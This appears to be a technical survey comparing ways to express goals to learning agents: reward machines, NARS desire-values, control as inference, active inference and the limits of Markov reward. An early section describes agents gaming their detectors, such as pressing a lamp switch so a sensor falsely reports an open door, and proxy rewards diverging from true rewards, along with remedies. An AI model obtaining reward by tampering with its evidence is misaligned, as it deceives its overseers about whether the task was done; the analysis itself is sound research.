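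That comparison matters because mistakes in code are systematic. Suppose the model writes a test for "key" that is true when the key is visible, rather than when the agent holds it. The machine then moves to u₁ as soon as the agent looks at the table, in every run, and gives any bonus for that step. Probabilities don't prevent this if the agent treats the code as reliable. A person reading the code could find the mistake in a minute, which is an advantage over a neural network that scores the agent's behaviour directly.

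### When the agent can change the evidence

An agent's own actions can also make a detector wrong. Suppose a light sensor reports "door open" when daylight comes through the doorway, but the lamp in the room also sets it off. While exploring, ONA presses the lamp switch three times, and "door open" follows each time. It forms the rule (switch within reach, press the switch) ⇒ door open, with as much evidence as if the action had really opened the door three times. By the earlier calculation, pressing the switch scores 0.79 and taking the key scores 0.70, so ONA presses the switch and receives its goal event, "door open", while the door stays shut.

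This can happen without ONA having any concept of deception. ONA selects actions to make G true, but it can check G only through its belief in G. If it credits whatever produces the belief, an action that produces the belief without G counts as a success, and ONA will choose that action over one that achieves G when it is quicker or more reliable. OpenNARS 3.1.0 gives a goal less processing time the more strongly it believes the goal has been achieved, so the false belief would also weaken the search for the key.

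Prob-IRM makes the connection between belief and reward explicit. Parac and colleagues give 1 for success and −1 for failure, and show that the agent's expected reward at each step is then:

(change in P(success)) − (change in P(failure))

An agent can earn this reward by gathering misleading evidence. Suppose "door open" is the only step in the machine, and a reflection makes the detector give a 30% probability of an open door at each look. After two looks, the agent's probability of success is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Prob-IRM ends a run once the probability of a final state reaches 0.5, so the run ends there and the agent has earned 0.51 for looking at a reflection. Discounted to the start of the run with γ = 0.9, this reward is worth 0.49, more than a real success that takes eight steps.

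Parac and colleagues illustrate the underlying flaw with an agent that stays beside a coffee machine. The probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 in two further steps, although the agent learns nothing new. They report that this made little difference in their experiments. In a test with several noisy detectors, however, small probabilities of success built up and could end runs too early when the agent used the correct hand-written reward machine. The learned reward machine did better because these probabilities built up more slowly. The agents could choose where to stand but could not alter a detector.

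One remedy is to train the agent on true rewards and use the detector only to inform its choices, as Li and colleagues do. The agent would then earn nothing for pressing the lamp switch and would learn to leave it alone. This works for tricks that the agent tries during training, but if it finds a new one after deployment, it has no true reward to correct it. Prob-IRM also receives the true outcome of each run, but uses it to decide when to replace the machine, which may not help if the detector is at fault.

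A more thorough remedy is to represent the door and the sensor separately. A planner could believe that pressing the switch lights the lamp, that the lit lamp makes the sensor read "door open", and that only the key opens the door. The plan to light the lamp then fails if the goal is an open door, because the planner predicts that the door will stay shut and the reading will be false, but it succeeds if the goal is the reading. To learn this distinction, the system needs evidence about the door that does not come from the light sensor, such as whether it can walk through. The designer could also make "lamp lit" an anti-goal, but that would block only a trick the designer already knows about, and it would stop the agent from using the lamp for anything else.

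Scalar reward has the same weakness if it comes from the same sensor. Pressing the switch would earn the Q-learner 1 immediately, compared with 0.9 for taking the key, so it would also light the lamp. More generally, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that developers who train language models often cannot specify the reward they want. They use a proxy instead, such as a learned model of human preferences, and assume that a higher proxy reward also means a higher true reward. This assumption fails for the lamp, because lighting it raises the proxy reward but not the true reward.

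Unlike a Q-table, a symbolic system can hold separate beliefs about the door and the report, but ONA as described here does so only if the designer provides separate events for them. The encodings also differ in how much an agent can gain by tampering. A belief cannot exceed certainty, so ONA gains no more from a false report than from a true one. A fault that gave the Q-learner a reward of 1,000 for lighting the lamp would make the lamp far more attractive than the door, unless the designer had capped the reward.

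## Can reward be written as a belief about what will happen?

Prob-IRM rewards an agent for raising its estimated probability of success. Two other frameworks express the whole reward function as probabilities. In *control as inference*, the agent assumes it will succeed and works out which actions it would then probably have taken. In *active inference*, the agent has a probability distribution over the outcomes it prefers and looks for actions whose predicted outcomes match that distribution. Both turn differences in reward into ratios of probabilities, so they preserve the size of a reward, which desire-values in NARS do not.

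### Assuming success and inferring the actions

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a binary variable O to every step of a Markov decision process. O = 1 means that the step was "optimal", and its probability rises exponentially with the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

This is a valid probability only if no reward is above 0. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) meets the condition by subtracting the largest possible reward, c, and also divides by a temperature τ:

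p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp((r(s, a) − c) / τ)

Let β = 1/τ be the weight on reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 4, opening the door counts as a success with probability 1, and any other step counts as one with probability e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. O can therefore indicate success even when the door does not open. The smaller the chance of this, the more strictly the agent pursues reward.

To choose its actions, the agent assumes that O = 1 at every step and asks which actions it probably took. Suppose that a run in the room lasts two steps. Before considering the reward, the agent treats all four sequences of actions as equally likely. Bayes' rule then multiplies each by the exponential of its weighted total reward:

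| Sequence | Total reward | Relative weight | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key, open the door | 1 | 54.6 | 0.948 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 1 | 0.017 |

The agent takes the key first with probability 0.965 and, once it has the key, opens the door with probability 0.982. Both probabilities approach 1 as β grows. If β is close to 0, the agent acts almost at random.

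Levine gets the same answer without listing sequences. He works backward from the last step, calculating for each state and action the probability that every step from then on is optimal. The logarithm of this probability behaves like a Q-value, except that a *soft maximum*, log Σ exp(Q), replaces the ordinary maximum. With β = 4, the soft maximum of rewards 1 and 0 is 1.005 when converted back to units of reward, which is close to the ordinary maximum of 1.

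This translation lets researchers use statistical methods to choose actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that every advance in approximate inference becomes a possible reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers can also use the same model to work out somebody's reward from their behaviour.

The survey adds that subtracting a constant from a bounded reward leaves the best policy the same. This is true if all runs have the same length, as in Levine's derivation, but can fail otherwise. Suppose opening the door takes three steps, and the agent can instead leave the room in one step, which ends the run with no reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the total for opening the door from 1 to −2 and the total for leaving from 0 to −1, so the agent now prefers to leave. Levine also describes a version that needs no subtraction because it uses exp(r)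 as a relative weight rather than a probability.

The discount factor can also be read as a belief. Levine shows that discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that each action has a probability of 1 − γ of ending all further reward. The Q-learner's value of 0.9 for taking the key is then the probability that it will open the door if each step has a 10% chance of ending the run early.

### Counting on luck

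When outcomes depend on chance, an agent that assumes success can favor a gamble over an action with a higher expected reward. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.7, and another gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With β = 4, the steady lever's relative weight is e^2.8, or 16.4, and the gamble's is ½e⁴ + ½, or 27.8. The agent therefore chooses the gamble 63% of the time, even though its expected reward is only 0.5.

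It does so because assuming success changes its beliefs about the lever as well as about its own actions. Given that it gambled and succeeded, the probability that the lever paid out is 0.982 rather than 0.5. Levine describes such an agent as behaving as if it had some control over its environment. When there is only one step and rewards are either 1 or 0, the problem does not change the ranking, because a higher chance of success always means a higher weight.

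Levine's solution is to hold the probabilities of the environment fixed and let the inference change only the policy. The agent then maximises

expected total reward + (1/β) × expected entropy of its choices

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same action and highest if it chooses every action with equal probability. This objective is called *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*. The agent now chooses the gamble 31% of the time instead of 63%, and even less often if β is larger. The procedure is still a form of approximate inference, but the agent no longer simply conditions on success.

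*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) raises a deeper objection, that exponentiated reward is not the probability that an action is optimal. For example, an agent might choose among three levers, each with a fixed reward. Lever A gives 0.5 and lever C gives 0.4. Lever B gives either 1 or 0, which the agent considers equally likely. A and B each have a 50% chance of being the best lever, and C has no chance. But an agent that weights the levers by their exponentiated expected rewards, with β = 4, chooses C a quarter of the time. It also treats A and B as equally good, although trying B once would show which is better. The paper reports that algorithms of this kind fail even in simple problems with a few levers, and can do badly in tasks that require long, deliberate exploration.

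### Preferring an outcome

Active inference began in neuroscience, as part of Karl Friston's free energy principle. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden states produce its observations and how its actions change those states. It updates its beliefs by minimising *variational free energy*, which measures how poorly they account for what it has observed. To act, it compares possible sequences of actions and favours those with a low *expected free energy*, G. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define G for a sequence of actions as:

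G = KL[Q(s) ‖ C(s)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Q(s) is the distribution of future states the agent predicts if it follows the sequence, and C(s) is the distribution it prefers. The KL divergence, the sum of Q(s) log(Q(s)/C(s)) over all states, measures how far the prediction is from the preference and is 0 if they are identical. Da Costa and colleagues call this term *risk*. The second term, *ambiguity*, is the average uncertainty about which observation o the agent would receive in each state. In the key-and-door room, the agent sees the state directly, so ambiguity is 0.

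A designer can convert a reward function R into preferences with the same exponential as before:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also removes the absolute level of the reward and keeps only the differences, so rewards of 5 and 6 produce the same preferences as rewards of 0 and 1. In the earlier example, one lever has a 20% chance of giving 10 coins and the other has a 90% chance of giving 1. With β = 1 and the number of coins as the reward, the risk is about 7.5 for the first lever and 8.8 for the second, so the agent chooses the first, as a reward maximiser would.

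*Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses active inference to adapt experiments while people are taking part in them, writes the quantity in another way:

G = −(expected information gain) − E[log C(o)]

This form uses preferences over observations. Its last term is an ordinary expected reward, where each outcome's reward is the logarithm of its preferred probability. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls the two parts *epistemic value* (the drive to reduce uncertainty) and *instrumental value* (the drive to achieve preferred outcomes). In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) also include information about the model itself, such as what happens when the agent tries the door with the key.

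Exploration is therefore part of the objective rather than an occasional random action. A unit of information is worth 1/β units of reward. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true provides log 2, or 0.69, units of information, which is worth 0.17 units of reward when β = 4. This value is the same whether the agent learns which box contains the key or which side of a coin is facing up under a cup, as long as its model includes both.

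### Why 98.2% beats 100%

The information term can make an active inference agent reject a certain success. Suppose there are two outcomes, success with a reward of 1 and failure with a reward of 0, and β is 4. The preferred probability of success is:

C(success) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.982

Compare an action that always succeeds with one that succeeds 98.2% of the time. Risk equals the expected surprise, which is the average of −log C over the outcomes, minus the entropy of the outcomes:

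| Action | Expected reward | Expected surprise | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 1 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Succeeds 98.2% of the time | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |

The less reliable action matches the preferences exactly, so it has the lower risk and the agent chooses it. Expected surprise alone would have ranked the actions correctly, but the entropy term reverses the order by crediting the agent for resolving uncertainty that its own choice created.

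With these numbers, any action that succeeds more than 95.1% of the time, but not always, ranks above certain success. The crowbar that works half the time does not benefit, since its risk is 1.33. The error shrinks quickly as β grows:

| Weight β | Preferred probability of success | Lowest success rate that ties with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 |

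The preferred probability falls short of 1 by about e^−β, so the loss of expected reward disappears as β approaches infinity.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the task has a finite number of steps and that the agent knows the reward function and every transition probability. If part of the state is hidden, the agent must also compute its beliefs about the state exactly.

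When several action sequences earn the same expected reward, the agent picks the one that leads to the most varied future states, adjusted for how much its observations would reveal about them. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, but a plan that ends in a coin toss also leads to varied states without giving the agent any more choices.

A fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to what happens along the way, so choosing the best one is not always the best way to act. Suppose an agent has two steps and faces two doors, only one of which will open. It can read a sign that shows which one, or pick up a crowbar that forces a door 70% of the time. The sequences "read the sign, try the left door" and "read the sign, try the right door" each succeed half the time. Standard active inference scores these fixed sequences and, if β is large, picks up the crowbar. An agent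 that expected to use the information on the sign would read it and succeed every time.

Da Costa and colleagues' guarantee that the standard method maximises reward therefore covers only agents that plan one step ahead. A later method, *sophisticated inference*, calculates expected free energy recursively, assuming that in each state that might follow an action, the agent will choose the next action with the lowest expected free energy. In the same limit, this gives the best policy over any finite number of steps, because it becomes identical to backward induction, the standard way of solving such a problem by working back from its last step.

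Raising β to get this guarantee weakens the influence of curiosity, because reward counts for more while the information term stays the same size. In the limit where active inference is certain to maximise reward, curiosity for its own sake only decides between plans with equal reward. The agent still gathers information that helps it get more reward, but so does any reward maximiser that plans properly. At a finite β, the agent also values information for its own sake and may give up some reward to get it. This can still help if the agent has yet to learn how its environment works, a case the proofs don't cover.

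*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* points out another difficulty, which is that existing methods minimise expected free energy with specialised procedures such as tree search or dynamic programming. But according to the free energy principle, behaviour should come from minimising variational free energy alone, so choosing actions should itself be a form of inference.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

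Da Costa and colleagues cite several studies in which active inference performed about as well as reinforcement learning and sometimes better, with marked improvements in environments that kept changing. They say it is still unclear whether the approach can handle the larger problems that reinforcement learners already solve. Comparing every sequence of actions takes a lot of computation, since four possible actions give 256 sequences of four steps and more than a million of ten.

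*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of the earlier work, and argues that active inference had not delivered major practical gains over the best reinforcement learners and had mostly rediscovered known ways of rewarding exploration. Its method, DAIF, starts from *distributional* reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average. DAIF groups similar states in a compressed internal representation and learns the returns from that, so it does not need to simulate the environment.

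They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task, or five if the input was camera images. The table shows the average rank by final return, where 1 is best. DTD3 is the same learner without the active inference component, and DSAC is a leading distributional learner. The rankings also include one or two other methods.

| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7 tasks) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
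| Walking and running robots (7) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Robots controlled from images (5) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

DAIF had the best average rank in every group, and also when Akgül and colleagues ranked the methods by learning speed. It took about 12% more computing time than DTD3. Ranks do not show how large the gains were, but the learning curves they present for three of the harder tasks show a clear lead. They say DAIF performs about as well as the best alternative on the tasks where it does not improve results.

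Another test used grids where the agent saw two coordinates but only one combination of them affected the result. As the distance to the reward grew, DAIF kept reaching it while a model-based learner and a distributional learner failed. On grids without this structure, DAIF did no better than the plain distributional learner. This supports the paper's explanation that the benefit comes from compressing the state.

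We learn less from the experiments about writing reward as a preference. Akgül and colleagues set the preferred distribution in proportion to the exponential of the return, so DAIF uses the same numerical reward as the methods it is compared with. They acknowledge that DAIF does not calculate expected free energy explicitly or separate information from reward. In their derivation, the part of active inference that chooses actions also reduces to expected reward plus policy entropy, the objective Levine derived from control as inference.

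Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences but did not compare their agents with a reinforcement learner. The agents had to cross an empty 3 × 3 grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, without knowing in advance what each move did. *Hard* preferences put nearly all the probability on one cell, while *soft* preferences spread it according to distance. Some agents had one preferred cell for the whole run, and others had a different one for each step. In the key-and-door room, the latter would prefer "key in hand" after one step and "door open" after two. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 attempts.

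All the agents with hard, step-by-step preferences reached the corner on every attempt from the eighth onward. Agents with only a final goal did worse: their success rate dropped sharply around the 50th attempt, and after that at least 60% of them succeeded on most attempts. But they discovered all six shortest routes, whereas the agents with step-by-step preferences kept to one and so learned less about the grid. The designer had in effect given those agents the solution, as designers do when they list a task's steps in a reward machine.

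The agents with only a final goal often assigned a higher probability to a route that failed than to one that worked. They still usually moved correctly, because they added up the probabilities of all the routes that began with each move instead of following the most probable route. An active inference agent's results can therefore depend on how it turns its beliefs about plans into an action, as well as on its preferences.

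### Giving a neural network the goal

The connection between value and belief is more direct in a *goal-conditioned* learner, whose network takes the desired state as an extra input. If reaching that state gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, the value of an action is exactly the probability of reaching the state. With discounting, it is the probability of reaching the state before the run ends by chance, as in Levine's reading of γ.

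In the room, one network could estimate the chance of reaching "door open", "key in hand" or "lamp lit". A designer who wants the lamp lit instead of the door open changes the network's input rather than the reward function. The network can also learn about one goal while pursuing another, because a run that fails to open the door may still show how to get the key. Like ONA, it can therefore use its experience for a new goal, although its estimates may be poor for goals unlike those it has practised. It stores only the chance of success, not the intermediate steps that ONA's rules show. Every goal earns the same reward, so the network's values do not show which goal is worth more.

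### Can a desire be a belief?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a desire can be a belief. On the view associated with David Hume, beliefs alone never move anyone to act; they only guide people in satisfying their desires. Some of Hume's opponents reply that desiring something can be the same as believing that it would be good. David Lewis attacked a precise version of this reply in his 1988 paper *Desire as belief*.

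*Desire Beyond Belief* explains that Lewis used decision theory, which represents beliefs by a probability function P and desires by a value function V. The *desire-as-belief thesis* then holds that every proposition A has a partner Å, roughly "A is good", such that for any rational person:

V(A) = P(Å)

In the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) is the average value of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. A simple version of his argument goes as follows:

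1. Learning that A is true should not change V(A), because V(A) already takes A for granted. Philosophers call this condition *Invariance*.
2. After somebody learns A, their probability for Å becomes P(Å | A). If desire equals belief both before and after, P(Å | A) must equal P(Å), so A and Å must be independent.
3. The thesis is supposed to hold whatever evidence a rational person has, but new evidence can make independent propositions dependent.

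Let A be "the door is open" and Å be "it is good for the door to be open". Suppose a person treats the two as independent and gives each a probability of ½. A reliable friend tells the person that at least one of them is true. Three of the four combinations remain, each with a probability of ⅓. Å is true in two of the three, so P(Å) is now ⅔ and, under the thesis, the desire for an open door is also ⅔. If the person then learns that the door is open, two combinations remain and Å is true in only one of them, so the desire must fall to ½, which contradicts Invariance.

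In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), John Broome replies that both sides should instead accept that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. If goodness is either 1 or 0, the expected goodness of an open door is P(Å | A) rather than P(Å). That probability is ½ both before and after the person learns that the door is open, so the contradiction disappears.

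Other replies question Lewis's assumptions. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis used. For example, if V(A) is the value of A as news, it drops to 0 once somebody knows A, because hearing A again is no news. Even without Invariance, the paper refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, including the simplest. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof rests on another assumption that is demonstrably false.

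*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) strengthens Lewis's result but also suggests ways around it. One is to use causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would cause rather than by what it would indicate. Another is to object that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams, 2010) responds that versions of the argument still work in some forms of causal decision theory, and that the form which blocks them has other problems. *Desire Beyond Belief* proposes that what counts as good may depend partly on the person's state of mind. The meaning of Å could then change as the person learns, which Lewis's argument does not allow.

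Control as inference and goal-conditioned learning both rate an action by the probability of success *given* that action, which is the kind of quantity Broome defends, so the argument does not refute them. For the same reason, the result about two levels of goodness does not rule out binary reward. The value of taking the key is P(success | take the key), not the probability of a separate proposition that taking the key is good. In control as inference, the designer must also supply the reward that defines success, so the agent's beliefs alone do not determine what it pursues.

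Lewis's proof would need a new version before it could apply to NARS, although NARS looks closer to the proof's target because its designers call desire a special type of belief. A desire-value measures how far an event leads to the desired state, and Non-Axiomatic Logic does not revise its truth-values by the rules of probability that the proof requires.

Active inference avoids this problem for a different reason. Its preferred distribution C has the form of a belief, but the agent does not update it on evidence as it would a belief. Torresan and colleagues note that C usually has to be fixed in advance, since these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. After failing to open the door a hundred times, the agent should expect the next attempt to fail, and Q will reflect that. If the agent revised C in the same way, it would come to prefer a shut door. Da Costa and colleagues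 allow an agent to learn C when it does not know which states are rewarding, but it learns from the rewards it receives rather than from how often each state occurs. In Hume's terms, Q is the agent's belief and C is its desire, even though both are probability distributions.

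## What can scalar reward express that goals cannot, and the reverse?

When a designer derives an active inference agent's preferences from a reward function, those preferences can express only what the reward function can. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is no restriction, because every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for, rather than confirming or rejecting it.

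### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a person's preference between lotteries over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The person compares lotteries rather than single histories because chance affects what happens. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onward, the person always likes the first policy's lottery at least as much as the second's.

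Their theorem concerns Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. A Markov reward function and a discount that agree with the preference exist exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. The discount may also vary with the latest observation and action, which is more generous than the usual fixed γ. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

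1. *Completeness.* The person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to judge them equally good. A designer who has no view on whether an open door is worth waking somebody violates this. Having no view differs from indifference. An indifferent designer would choose the open door as soon as it came with an extra coin, but this designer might still have no view.
2. *Transitivity.* If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Suppose a designer compares three routes by majority on speed, safety and energy use. If the order is A, B, C for speed, B, C, A for safety and C, A, B for energy, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
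3. *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Suppose a designer wants as many coins as possible, provided that the chance of an alarm is at most 50%. One coin and no alarm then beats ten coins and a certain alarm. But if a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its choice or nothing, the ten coins carry only a 50% chance of an alarm. The designer now prefers them, by an average of 5 coins to 0.5.
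4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who accepts no risk of an alarm for any number of coins violates this. A coin is better than nothing, and nothing is better than an alarm. But a gamble between the coin and the alarm is worse than nothing if it carries any risk of an alarm, and better than nothing if it carries none, so there is no break-even point.
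5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. The corridor task violates this. On its own, visiting the door is worth no more than standing still, but it is worth more once the agent has picked up the key. No factor turns a difference of zero into a positive one.

The first four axioms give every history h a utility u(h). The fifth makes it possible to calculate that utility one step at a time, where t·h means step t followed by history h:

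u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Without the fifth axiom, the change in utility at each step still serves as a reward, but it may depend on the entire history. A better memory can therefore fix a violation of the fifth axiom, but not of the other four.

Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate axioms like these. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from how they express it. This reply does not address the designer who limits the chance of an alarm to 50%, because that limit is part of the goal. Such limits are common in engineering and law, and people don't normally call them irrational.

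A plain goal satisfies the first four axioms if the agent maximises its chance of success. If the goal is to open a door, the utility is 1 for histories in which the door opens and 0 for all others. In this respect a goal is a special case of a reward over histories. It has only two levels, so it cannot express that one success is worth ten times another.

A designer could get around this with an artificial lottery that always counts ten coins as a success and counts one coin as a success with probability 0.1. The earlier lever that paid ten coins would then have a 0.2 chance of success, and the one that paid one coin a 0.09 chance, in proportion to their expected numbers of coins. But the designer has to know the largest possible reward in advance, and the goal still encodes a numeric reward.

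### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose an agent starts at the left of two levers. At each lever it can push or pull, and either action moves it to the other lever. The state records only which lever the agent is at. The designer accepts two policies, "push left, pull right" and "pull left, push right", and rejects the two that take the same action at both levers.

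A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each action at each lever. Let L be the reward for the policy's action at the left lever and R the reward for its action at the right lever. The pattern repeats every two steps, so the policy's return is:

V = (L + γR) / (1 − γ²)

Now add up the returns of the two accepted policies, and do the same for the two rejected ones. Each sum includes both rewards for the left lever and both rewards for the right lever, so the sums are equal:

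V(push, pull) + V(pull, push) = V(push, push) + V(pull, pull)

If both accepted policies had higher returns than both rejected ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones for any γ below 1.

The difficulty comes from accepting both policies. If the designer wanted only "push left, pull right", a reward of 1 for each of those actions would be enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that any single policy that fixes one action for each state is optimal under some Markov reward.

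A temporal formula can state the lever task directly as "always follow a push with a pull and a pull with a push". A reward can also express the task if the state records the agent's last action, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite. This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' conclusion that the task violates only the fifth axiom.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment, a linear program can find a matching reward in polynomial time or show that none exists. A reward found for one environment may not carry over to others, since a task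 can have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Several objectives, risk and the way back

Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They argue that learners rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also favour the better of two imperfect policies. They examine three families of tasks and find that Markov reward cannot express most of the tasks in each family.

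In the first family, a designer combines several rewards into one objective. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. This excludes maximising the lowest of the rewards, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another. The delivery robot that had to carry some parcels and some letters falls into this group.

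Scalar reward cannot express strict priority, such as avoiding alarms first and collecting coins second. If the penalty for an alarm equals the reward for 1,000 coins, a one-in-10,000 risk of an alarm lowers expected reward by only a tenth of a coin, so the agent will accept that risk to collect one coin. With a higher penalty, the agent will still accept smaller risks. However, in a finite environment where the agent never acts at random, a large enough penalty selects the same best policy as strict priority, so the limitation is much less serious for a designer who needs only the best policy.

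The second family concerns risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of somebody who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. If the choice ends the run, the designer can capture this preference by using the square root of each amount as the reward. The guaranteed option is then worth 2.24, and the gamble averages 1.66.

This no longer works when rewards accumulate. Suppose the first coin is worth 1 to the user and the second only 0.4. The right reward for picking up a coin then depends on whether the agent already has one, which a Markov reward cannot reflect unless the state includes the number of coins. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every sequence of states and actions the same way, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Rescaling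 and shifting the return doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk, so changing the reward cannot apply any of the standard risk-averse utility functions to the return. The square root can still work for a single choice because the proof assumes that the rankings agree on all sequences, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment.

Adding information to the state does not let scalar reward express every attitude to risk. Suppose a designer scores each policy by its average number of coins minus three times the variance. One certain coin scores 1 and no coin scores 0, but a 50% chance of one coin scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. The designer prefers a coin to nothing but prefers nothing to a 50% chance of a coin, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss a two-step example with a variance penalty and attribute the problem to their fifth axiom.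 In their example, recording the first reward in the state is enough to make the right policy optimal, but the one-step coin example shows that a variance penalty can also violate independence, which memory cannot fix.

The third family consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designer can penalize the states from which the agent cannot return, but those states may be different in another environment. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

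A planner can check this instruction by searching for a way back before each action, if its beliefs about actions are correct. A reinforcement learner with a model of its environment could do the same. But the temporal formulas used with reward machines cannot express the instruction, because they describe a single history and the instruction requires a logic that covers alternative futures.

Skalse and Abate add that specialised reinforcement learning algorithms exist for some tasks in each of the three families, so the limits apply to scalar Markov reward rather than to reinforcement learning as a whole.

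### How far does memory help?

A reward machine is one way to add memory. Xu and colleagues prove that in episodic tasks, where every run has a maximum length, a reward machine can exactly reproduce any reward function that depends on the history of symbols and takes finitely many values. The kind of machine they use is a *finite reward automaton*, which outputs one of finitely many numbers at each transition.

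The proof builds a machine with a separate state for every history, so that each transition can output whatever reward that history earns. In the corridor, each step brings the key, the door or neither. For runs of ten steps, a machine built as a tree of histories has

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = 29,524 states.

The corridor's actual machine needs only two states and an end state. The theorem guarantees that a machine exists, but not that it is small enough to be useful. A Q-learner with the larger machine would learn very slowly because it would rarely or never visit most of the states.

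The theorem needs the step limit because the limit makes the number of possible histories finite. Without it, the theorem fails for the earlier task of paying in as many coins as the agent has collected. A machine with n states must reach the same state after two different numbers of coins between 0 and n. From then on it gives the same reward for the same payments, even though they can be correct for only one of those numbers. Gaon and Brafman consider only history-dependent rewards that a finite automaton can recognise, because they regard unrestricted ones as too complex for practical use.

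The other condition, that the reward takes finitely many values, is easy to meet in episodic tasks. Xu and colleagues remark that a finite number of histories can produce only finitely many values. They also show that an automaton can approximate any bounded reward by rounding it. For rewards between 0 and 1, rounding in steps of 0.01 requires 101 values.

This theorem complements the one by Bowling and colleagues. Any preference that satisfies the first four axioms has a reward that depends on the history. If runs also have a step limit and the symbols record everything that matters to the person, a reward machine can give that reward. In episodic tasks, memory can therefore always make up for a violation of the fifth axiom, but hard limits on probabilities and strict priorities still have no exact equivalent.

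### How a discount changes the goal

A designer may also change a goal by accident while turning it into a reward. Suppose the agent can reach the door by two routes. One takes 10 steps and always works. The other takes 2 steps and works half the time, and failure ends the run. Opening the door earns a reward of 1 on the last step, so the first route is worth γ⁹ and the second ½γ:

| Route | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Chance of success |
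|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, certain | 0.39 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 steps, 50% | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

The learner gambles with γ = 0.9 and takes the certain route with γ = 0.99. Its preference changes at γ = 0.917. An agent that maximises its chance of success takes the certain route in both cases.

The gamble makes sense given the learner's discount. Levine reads the discount as a 10% risk at each step that the run ends, and on that reading the short route succeeds more often. A discount therefore suits tasks where delay is dangerous or otherwise undesirable, but it misrepresents the aim of a designer who only wants the door open.

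Raising γ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To prefer a 100-step route that always works to a 2-step route that works 99% of the time, the learner needs a γ above about 0.9999. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that the necessary value depends on how the environment works, which the designer usually doesn't know. They add that learning becomes slower and less stable as γ approaches 1.

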